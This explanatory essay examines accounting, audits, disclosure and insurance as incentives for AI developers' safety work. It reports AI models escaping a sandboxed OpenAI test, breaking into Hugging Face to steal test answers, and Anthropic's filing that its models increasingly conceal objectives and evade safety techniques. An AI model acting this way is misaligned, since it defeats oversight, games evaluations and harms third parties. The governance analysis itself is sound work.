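# Accounting, audits and reputation as incentives for AI developers

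## Why safety work at AI companies is hard to reward

AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train advanced AI models. They spend part of their money on safety, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities before release and guarding them against theft. A government can demand such work through direct regulation, which requires or forbids certain conduct and penalises violations. Under another group of proposals, developers would keep records to a common standard, outsiders would check the records, and customers, investors and insurers would favour the companies that did well. The state would have a limited role or none. These proposals are modelled on financial reporting, where investors rely on accounts that a company prepares and an independent firm checks.

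The proposals respond to two economic problems. Outsiders cannot see how careful a developer is, so they have no good way to reward it for being careful. And much of the harm from a careless developer would fall on people who never dealt with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, treats these problems separately, as "information asymmetries" and "market failures". The distinction matters because accounts and audits address the first problem by giving outsiders information, but do much less about the second.

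### Care that outsiders cannot see

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the standard account of hidden quality, using second-hand cars as its example. Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars sell at one price, p, and only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which makes it worth 3/2 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than the price, whatever p is, so nobody buys and trade stops.

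AI models do sell, so the milder version of the argument applies to them. When buyers judge a product by the average quality of its group, most of the return on one seller's good quality goes to the group. A developer that doubles its testing budget pays the full cost itself, but the result is a slight improvement in the reputation of AI models in general. Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names (which give disappointed customers a way to retaliate).

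A developer chooses how much care to take with each new model, whereas a used car's quality is already fixed when it is sold. Moral hazard is economists' term for the temptation to take less care when others cannot see it or will bear the consequences. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analyses a case in which someone pays for work but sees only the result, which depends partly on the worker's effort and partly on luck. The best contract then ties pay to the result, with bonuses and penalties in proportion to how strongly the result suggests effort or the lack of it. Because the worker's pay now depends partly on luck, and the worker dislikes risk, both sides settle for less effort than they would have agreed on if effort were visible. In the paper's numerical example, a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks puts in exactly half as much effort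 as he would if it were visible.

Results are an especially poor guide when the feared accident is rare, because a careful developer and a careless one would both most probably get through a year without a catastrophe. That makes direct inspection more valuable, even when it is imperfect. Under Holmstrom's main theorem, any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can leave both parties better off, so an audit need not be perfect to be worth having. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers some practical support, citing government institutes in Britain and the United States whose testing found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, although these were state bodies and not auditors created by a market. Holmstrom's worker, however, has only one kind of effort to give. Where there are many kinds, Goodhart's law applies, and a measure loses its value as a guide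 once people earn rewards for scoring well on it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know which data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did in internal tests, while outsiders do not. Developers also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders cannot simply rebuild a leading model to check, since that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers have and people bringing legal claims lack: the model, the data, the design documents, the logs of how the system behaved in use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. An order to hand over files would not supply the last three.

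Outsiders want some information about AI models that nobody has. The used-car seller in Akerlof's model can tell a good car from a bad one, but developers often cannot do the equivalent, because present tests are unreliable guides to both what a model can do and how it will behave in real use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if legal duties began only when a developer found a dangerous property in a model, developers would have a reason not to look. They were writing about statutes, but developers would have the same reason if investors or ratings firms punished bad news without asking how hard a company had searched for it.

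Where someone does know an AI system's quality, disclosure should help buyers, but it is unclear how much they need to know. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) examines this with a simulated market in which some AI systems are good, some are lemons, and users see full, partial or no information about each one. With full disclosure, users' choices match true quality. Even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if a low mark reliably identifies lemons. However, the simulation includes only harm to the user who picks a bad system and leaves out harm to anyone else.

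### Harm to people outside the deal

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke harms the neighbours. The owner counts the cost of fuel and labour but not the neighbours' doctors' bills, and so produces too much. This can happen even if the neighbours know exactly what comes out of the chimney, because they are not the factory's customers.

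Even a perfect audit may not make a worthwhile precaution profitable. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $10 million and prevent an expected $30 million of harm, $4 million of it to customers and the rest to strangers. If customers can't see the precaution, they pay nothing extra for it. After a perfect audit, they would pay up to $4 million more. The developer would still lose at least $6 million, although society would gain $20 million. If the customers' share of the harm were $12 million, the audit alone could make the precaution profitable.

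A developer's incentive to prevent harm therefore depends largely on who gets hurt. A chatbot that gives a travel agency's clients bad advice embarrasses the agency, which can switch to another developer. When someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim can't apply that pressure because they aren't the developer's customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that incentives weaken further when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

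Even within the supply chain, a developer may not be fully rewarded for safety work that its customers can see. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for consumers. Everyone can see what happened at the earlier stages, but the developer may still spend too little, because the fee returns only part of the value its safety work creates. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each hopes to gain an advantage over the others. Market incentives can therefore fall short even for everyday errors, which are easier for the market to handle than the catastrophes the model leaves out.

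*What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) describes economists' two classic answers to externalities. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause. Ronald Coase observed in 1960 that the parties might bargain instead. For example, a landlord could pay a factory to cut its smoke and recover the money through higher rents. Such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiation costs and no great gap in knowledge between the parties. Helbling notes that bargaining will probably fail if nobody can verify the precautions a polluter promises. Audits would remove that obstacle, but they would not help the future victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack find each other and negotiate with the developer beforehand.

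Information has more effect when a court can use it. Liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, so a company has to count strangers' losses among its own costs. Claimants need evidence that developers hold, and a reliable record of who decided what would help them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the big developers are too poor to pay for damage they cause, but suggests that courts are unlikely to hold them liable for some harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because causation is so hard to establish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a conclusion roughly in line with the calculation above. It finds that audits and certificates are valuable signals because they are hard to fake, but that liability rules have to restore the incentive where both the harm to others and the gap in knowledge are large,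 because disclosure will not.

### How financial reporting does it

Most of the proposals borrow from public companies' financial reporting, in which each step makes up for a weakness in the one before. For example, a software company that signs a three-year contract in December might want to show as much of the revenue as possible in that year's accounts.

Accounting standards determine how much revenue a company may report from a contract. The United States uses Generally Accepted Accounting Principles so that two companies with the same contract report the same figure. The company keeps records of the contract, invoice and payment so that someone else can retrace what happened. Internal controls are procedures meant to prevent or catch a particular failure. For example, a control might stop a salesman from approving the entry for a sale that earns him a commission. Some companies also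 employ internal auditors, who test whether the controls are well designed and work.

Management prepares the financial statements, and an outside auditor, an independent accounting firm, examines them. *All About Auditors* (2002), an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that enforces securities law, describes the process. The auditor first learns how the internal controls work, then inspects books, watches procedures, asks questions and seeks confirmations. In this case, one might be a letter from the customer confirming that the contract exists. If the evidence does not support the figures, the auditor must make the company change them or decline to issue the standard report.

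A company could pressure an auditor that it pays, so two further safeguards exist. The audit committee, made up of members of the company's board of directors, oversees the auditor so that the managers whose figures are being audited do not. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the failure of Enron's auditor and other scandals, registers audit firms, writes the standards for their work, inspects them and disciplines them. PCAOB's *Furthering Our Special Relationship* describes both the audit committee and the PCAOB as responses to threats to the credibility of financial reporting.

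Investors and lenders come last. They decide whether to buy, hold, sell or lend, and the price they put on a company's shares and debt gives its managers their reason to care about the auditor's opinion.

In the United States, this chain rests on securities law. Federal law has required listed companies to publish audited reports for more than 90 years, according to PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Companies must also maintain internal controls over financial reporting and assess them regularly, according to *Capital Markets 101* (2021), a primer from the audit profession's Center for Audit Quality (CAQ). The US Code's *Audit requirements* (2019) even prescribes some of the auditor's procedures, including ones for detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the figures. "Without direct regulation" is therefore a matter of degree. Securities law leaves a company free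 to lose money as long as it reports the loss truthfully. A law for AI could similarly require developers to report their safety work honestly while letting them decide how much of it to do.

American private companies are not required to publish audited accounts, but those that do pay less for their debt, according to research that the SEC (2021) cites. This supports the case for relying on markets, though financially sound companies may be the most likely to volunteer. The evidence also concerns lenders, who stand to lose their own money if the figures are wrong.

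The analogy with financial accounting is weak from the start, because accountants can add up dollars and nobody has a comparable unit for safety. AI developers publish safety frameworks that state what risks they test for and how they will respond, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow them.

### The case for markets and the case for law

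*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the general argument for relying more on financial incentives and less on rules. It discusses insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. These need no inspector to enforce them, because an insurer can raise the premium, a large customer can buy elsewhere and an investor can decline to invest. Many firms already hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot judge its risks, so a developer that could demonstrate lower risk should win contracts and raise capital on better terms, and its rivals would have to follow. Investors also manage large sums. One per cent of the assets managed by hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds is about $330 billion, while Open Philanthropy, a major charitable funder, gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023, though Tomei, Jain and Franklin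 acknowledge that the figures are not comparable.

Their formula for what an AI investment is worth to an investor shows both the strength of the idea and its limit:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. With an expected return of 100, a spread of 40 and a λ of 0.5, the investment is worth 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 80. If good disclosure halves the spread, the investment is worth 90, so the developer gains from being open. But E(X) counts only private returns, and Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that harm to others is left out unless someone explicitly includes it. They also acknowledge that poor information may make investors too timid or too bold, but they don't estimate which is true in AI, so it is uncertain whether better disclosure would send more or less money to risky projects.

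Tomei and colleagues rely on the state more in their examples than in their argument. Their main examples of procurement are the US military and NASA. In their case study of investors, BP lost 55% of its market value after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, but it also paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, so shareholders had legal penalties as well as reputational damage to fear. This doesn't refute their argument, because they don't claim that markets alone can protect society, and they want policymakers to help build the system. They also warn that inconsistent metrics in "sustainable" investment funds encouraged companies to look good with little effort, and that the same could happen in AI as "safety washing".

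Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, published the opposing case in August 2026. Its paper, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes that the government set binding minimum standards, examine developers itself and impose every penalty. Private auditors, under supervision modelled on the PCAOB, might one day do some of the checking on whether developers follow their safety frameworks. The government would always keep the job of judging whether those frameworks are adequate, because a company that writes its own standard can also rewrite it when the standard becomes inconvenient. This is a strong argument against audits that test a company only against its own promises.

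It does not show that the state would do the job well. Major laws take years to pass while models improve from month to month, and Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that governments have little technical expertise in AI. Tsoy finds that minimum safety levels raise spending on safety, but that strict ones cut profits and might drive a developer out of the market. The private alternative is also short of capacity, as ARI sees no healthy market of independent verifiers today.

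Developers in late 2026 already face some legal requirements and much informal pressure. The EU's AI Act sets transparency and safety duties for general-purpose models. By August, three US states required developers to publish safety frameworks, and the federal government was, according to ARI, regularly blocking releases on criteria it had not specified. In September, developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

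How much accounts, audits and reputation could add to this, or how much of it they could replace, is partly an empirical question. Economists have worked out the conditions under which a good reputation restrains a company. Other researchers have studied how people game the measures used to judge them, and have run randomised experiments on paid auditors and on sellers with reputations to lose. Older industries have long experience of public grades, rating agencies and self-policing, and AI developers now have a short record of their own. This evidence can't count for or against the proposals until it is clear what they would require a developer to write down.

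## Proposed accounting rules and audit trails

After the 1929 stock market crash, the professional body for American accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles", drawn from methods that businesses had developed over centuries to track their own money. Laws of 1933 and 1934 then required companies that sold shares to the public to report in a standard format, but left the details to the accountants. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) argues that standards for AI could develop the same way. Developers already use their own measures to monitor and adjust their systems. O'Reilly wants them to share those measures, agree how to calculate each one and report the results regularly, perhaps some of them only to auditors. He cares more about the controls a company uses every day than about the test scores it publishes for marketing. The law would require companies to report, and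 investors and lenders would do much of the scrutinising.

Starting from measures already in use keeps costs down and keeps regulators from inventing rules that sound sensible but don't work. But a merchant who kept bad books lost his own money, so he had a reason to improve them. Developers have had no such reason to improve their measures of harm to strangers, and they may not have any such measures. The AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly co-directs, admits that it made little progress at first because it struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. It now focuses more on telemetry, the automatic logs and dashboards that engineers use to monitor running software, because companies already keep those.

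### Counting what went into a model

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses on a model, is one of the few things about AI that people can count. It roughly tracks how capable a model is, so lawmakers use it to identify models that need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Applying that threshold requires deciding which operations count, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for doing so.

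The choice matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Training the student can take little compute because the compute-intensive learning happened in the teacher. Suppose one unit of compute is 10²⁴ operations, which makes the EU threshold 10 units. A developer uses 60 units to train a teacher. It then uses 2 units for generating training examples with the teacher, 3 for abandoned student training runs, 4 for the final run, and 2 for testing whether the student could help someone build a weapon.

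| Counting rule | Sum | Total | Over 10 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run only | 4 | 4 | No |
| All work on the student, except safety tests | 4 + 3 + 2 | 9 | No |
| Casper and colleagues' rule | 4 + 3 + 2 + 60 | 69 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues' rule, if the teacher is another company's free, open model | 4 + 3 + 2 | 9 | No |

The same student can thus have a reported compute of 4 units or 69. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute the developer uses to produce the finished system, including the teacher and abandoned attempts. They cite V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek had partly distilled into V3. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, recommended rules that would let a developer omit the teacher. The European Commission's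 2025 draft guidelines would count it.

Casper and colleagues would exempt two kinds of compute from the count. The first is the compute behind open resources that a developer got for free, since records of how others made them are often poor and anyone can use them. A developer could exploit this exemption by releasing its own half-finished model and then building on it, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. The second is compute for work that only reduces risks to society. In the last row of the table, counting the 2 units of weapons testing would raise the total from 9 to 11, and the developer could escape regulation by testing less. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, and a developer could label almost anything as safety, so Casper and colleagues would require it to justify each exemption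 in writing, in enough detail for someone to check.

Their other principles cover how to count and report. Developers may use reasonable estimates, for instance when they buy another company's model outputs and can only infer the compute from the price. They must list each activity with its purpose, the calculation and the evidence for any exemption. Regulators should set separate thresholds for money and compute, because human-written text is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-written text is cheap but uses a lot of it. Regulators should also revise the thresholds and rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

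Compute accounting measures the size of a project. A developer can account for its compute perfectly and still be reckless, so outsiders also need a record of what the developer found out and what it decided to do.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A company under investigation may be tempted to improve its records. A tamper-evident log makes that detectable, using a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, finding a second text that produces the same string is not feasible. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it:

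hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function. Imagine three entries at a developer, with hashes shortened to four characters:

1. On 3 March a tester records that a new model wrote working malware in 12 of 50 attempts. The hash of this entry is 9c41.
2. On 4 March a security researcher objects to releasing the model. The entry includes 9c41, and its own hash is e07b.
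3. On 6 March a manager overrules the objection and approves the release. The entry includes e07b, and its own hash is 52fd.

That evening the company sends the last hash, or digest, 52fd, to an outsider such as an auditor. A year later criminals use the model in an attack, and someone at the company changes "12 of 50" to "2 of 50". The first entry no longer produces 9c41, so it no longer matches the second. The culprit can quickly recalculate the later hashes, so a chain kept entirely inside the company offers little protection against the company itself. But the recalculated chain will no longer end in 52fd, so comparing it with the outsider's copy of the hash will reveal the change.

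The digest proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered those three entries since 6 March. It does not prove that the model wrote malware 12 times, or that the tester didn't run the test five times and record the best result. It also can't reveal an objection that the researcher made aloud but nobody wrote down. A company that sends a digest only once a month also has up to a month to alter entries before sending it. To find false or missing entries, an auditor would have to compare the log with records from elsewhere, such as invoices for rented computers, outside testers' own copies of their results, and interviews with staff.

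### What belongs in the log

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list what developers might report, most of which would come from such a log. For a training run, they want the model's design, compute, data and training objectives. They also want the results of internal and external safety tests, any evidence of dangerous abilities, and descriptions of safeguards and internal reviews, including occasions when these failed or the company went without them. The incidents they want reported include near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was harmed.

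A record of overruled objections would show what a company knew when it took a risk. Kierans and colleagues recommend that developers document the trade-offs they make between risks and other goals, and their reasons. They draw on research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance with the rules. A useful entry would name the person who objected and the person who decided, and include the evidence and the reason given.

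Deciding what counts as an incident is harder, as an escape in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment without internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI explained its part five days later.

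OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face breach, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the breach met all those conditions. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to supply the information needed to answer such questions, so the duty to report should not depend on the answers. They propose that developers report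 events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure.

The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Outsiders wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. A good log would contain most of that information.

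### Reporting incidents to investors

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed American companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days on Form 8-K, which companies use for important events between their regular reports. They must also describe in their annual report, Form 10-K, how they manage such risks. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for AI, with a new 8-K item for incidents and a standing 10-K section on who oversees a company's AI, how it tests its systems and which suppliers it depends on. They believe the cybersecurity rule made disclosures faster and easier to compare, though they partly credit strong enforcement.

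To see what companies now disclose about AI, researchers collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classified the tone of those with enough text as positive (4,952), negative (1,367) or neutral (1,121). Most of the filings concerned deals and financial matters, and few mentioned safety. The results suggest that companies mainly use the form for good news, though the counts can't show how many bad events companies didn't disclose.

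Disclosure then depends on whether a fact is material. Under American case law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its size. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. If the developer would have to pay for all of it, the expected cost is $200 million. If claimants could trace only $500 million of the damage to the developer, the expected cost is $5 million, and a company with billions in revenue might reasonably not mention the flaw, even though the danger to the public is the same.

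Strauss and colleagues regard materiality as a strength, because investors, courts and boards already understand it. An incident is reportable when it meaningfully affects the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Their examples of AI incidents include major outages, errors that require a company to compensate many customers, and significant changes to safety guardrails. Securities disclosure therefore covers harm to outsiders only when it might also cost shareholders money. The Hugging Face breach caused limited financial harm, so even a listed company might have judged a similar escape immaterial unless customers left because of it.

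In 2025 it also missed the most important companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private. A 2012 law had made it easier for large companies to stay private by raising the number of shareholders at which a company must register with the SEC from 500 to 2,000 and excluding employees paid in shares from the count. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse those changes.

### What Anthropic's filings reveal

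In October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. The cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy, because the SEC requires companies to disclose information but leaves them responsible for getting it right.

An amended version followed on 2 November. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million after a $974 million profit the quarter before, mainly because it had bought expensive computing capacity on short-term contracts. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. These figures matter for safety because a company with such large bills has a strong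 reason not to delay a model for further testing.

The accounts also show the benefits and limits of common rules. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. By the company's own adjusted measure, which leaves out stock-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, it made an operating profit of 15% of revenue. Readers can reconcile these results because they know what each one includes. But financial accountants, too, have to decide what to count. The $895 billion in commitments excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

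The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, by the count in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors learn a good deal from these disclosures, but can't use them to compare Anthropic with OpenAI as they can with revenue figures. Accounting rules have no category for safety, so a developer that published its safety spending would have to choose its own definition.

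Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing treats harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the filing with his own register of 103 AI risks and found that it mentioned people's over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned their loss of skills. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else. The proposal has some legal basis because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as its shareholders' interests, and report periodically on how it has served those people.

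Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right about the second point, that weakens the case for market-based proposals, because a company that expected investors to reward such willingness would have advertised it. Both critics were writing about the October version of the filing. The November amendment added text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

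### Secrecy, cost and false precision

Detailed records of how a developer trains and protects its models would be valuable to rivals and thieves. Kolt and colleagues would therefore share information about training only with governments. They would share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts too, and with other developers that contribute information of their own. The two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a method for making a model follow its developer's intentions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. Tamper-evident logs help a little with confidentiality. An outsider who holds a digest of the log can't read the entries from it, so the log itself can stay on the company's premises until an auditor inspects it. How much the auditor must see depends on the assurance level, meaning how much confidence the audit's conclusion is meant to warrant.

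Developers also have reason to fear that their own records will be used against them in court. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and a log of overruled objections would be far more useful to a claimant. Some companies would respond by discussing objections without recording them. Kierans and colleagues reply that good documentation can reduce a careful company's liability, and that keeping none is also risky. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even where the whole industry does less. Although tugboats commonly had no working radio receiver, a court in a 1932 case faulted one for lacking it because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. If some developers kept good logs at low cost, a court might similarly fault another for having none. That gives voluntary standards some force, but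 a developer with a lot to hide might still prefer to risk having no log.

The amount of work logging takes depends mainly on how much people have to write. Software can record a training run automatically, but somebody has to explain why a test was adequate or an exemption was justified. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which take less time than a new report for each release and don't encourage companies to rush their assessments before a launch. After an incident, a developer could send a brief notice at once and the details when the emergency is over. Arnold and Llerena would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments, since developers may be tempted not to look for bad news.

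False precision is harder to fix. A total of 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations looks like a measurement even if part of it rests on a guess about a supplier's computers. Financial accounts also include estimates, and Casper and colleagues would handle estimates of computation similarly, with written justifications and published guidance on acceptable margins of error. That would make the count more accurate, but readers could still mistake it for a measure of danger, and developers could learn to game it. Incident counts are even easier to misread. A developer that logs forty near misses in a year may be more careless than one that logs four, or it may be looking harder for them, and an investor can't tell which from the numbers alone.

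## Proposed outside audits, certificates and insurance

An auditor who had read the forty near-miss reports and questioned the people who wrote them could tell an investor whether the company was careless or vigilant. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI and several dozen co-authors published in January 2026, sets out a plan for such audits. The auditor would check a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The developer would let the auditor see its confidential records, and the public would get a summary of the conclusions.

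### What the auditor examines

The plan covers four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, a model behaving in ways nobody intended, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

Auditors would examine the whole company, because a true finding about one product can mislead. A public chatbot may pass every test while the company's engineers use a stronger version without its filters. A safe system may become dangerous when someone connects it to a new tool. A company may protect its public service but leave its stored models poorly secured, and thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study computing hardware and decision-making as well as models. If a developer can't say what a tenth of its computers did last month, it may have trained a model that the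 auditor doesn't know about.

Developers will not hand over their secrets without protection. An auditor could work on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop the company supplies, and different auditors could see different parts of the business. The auditor would also need to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

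The findings would also expire. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and a material change would suspend or downgrade it until the auditor did a new review. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and would review releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would monitor everyday changes. But there is no agreed definition of a material change to an AI model yet. A strict definition would keep certificates suspended almost constantly, while a loose one would let developers advertise an audit after the model had changed too much for the findings to apply.

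### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how far an audit can be trusted. For example, a developer might claim that it tested a new model's hacking ability before release and found no serious danger. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for a few weeks and may find a danger that the company missed. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the record of the release decision and checks that the model on sale is the one it examined. These checks should expose sloppy testing or a company that reported only its best results, but probably not a second, more dangerous model that the company kept secret. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch every major training run as it happened. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that the company might forge its logs, and would inspect the computer chips for tampering.

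| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | Time and rough cost | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, which it can query in several versions with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about its training and its other activities | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible, with pilots already done |
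| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of several systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computer use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving it | Months; $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with better protection for secrets and standard methods |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and safety decisions, and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
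| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs of all computing, the hardware itself, and unannounced visits by several independent teams | That established cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

These costs are guesses, but they are tiny compared with Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Skilled people are harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of leading models.

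They recommend AAL-1 for every developer of leading models and, for now, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. Outside auditors have since begun working inside some developers. Both levels can catch mistakes and negligence, but they largely assume that the company is honest. An auditor would need AAL-3 to have a good chance of catching deliberate deception like Enron's at an AI developer.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks its work

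An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften a bad report. Under the proposed rules, the fee could not depend on the result, the lead auditor could not own shares in the company, and people moving between developers and audit firms would face a cooling-off period. One client also should not provide too much of an auditor's income, and other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only leading AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, and few firms could expect to get that many.

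Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Government would have the final say on the standards, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board's seats. Several governments might share the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could capture the organisation.

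An overseer can punish a bad audit, but auditors would still have an incentive to be lenient if the companies they audit pay them. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in high-risk sectors and an industry-wide levy as other possible sources of payment. It does not choose among them because there is little evidence about how they perform, although economists have run a randomised trial on the pay of pollution auditors in India. At AAL-3, however, someone other than the company would have to pay, so the higher levels depend on a new way of paying for audits as well as on new technology.

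Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on one or two AI companies for funding. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a single organisation to accredit evaluators and fund them. With a levy or clearinghouse, an auditor's income would no longer depend on satisfying its client. But developers that don't want an audit would have little reason to contribute to a voluntary fund, so it would probably rely on charities and the more cautious companies.

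### Who sets the standard

Several proposals would have private organisations write the standards for AI developers as well as audit against them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version "regulatory markets". The government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must choose a regulator and pay it, but can switch to another. Competition should push the regulators to find cheaper and better methods, which may include using AI to monitor AI. It could also push them to be lenient, so the government must be willing to revoke licences.

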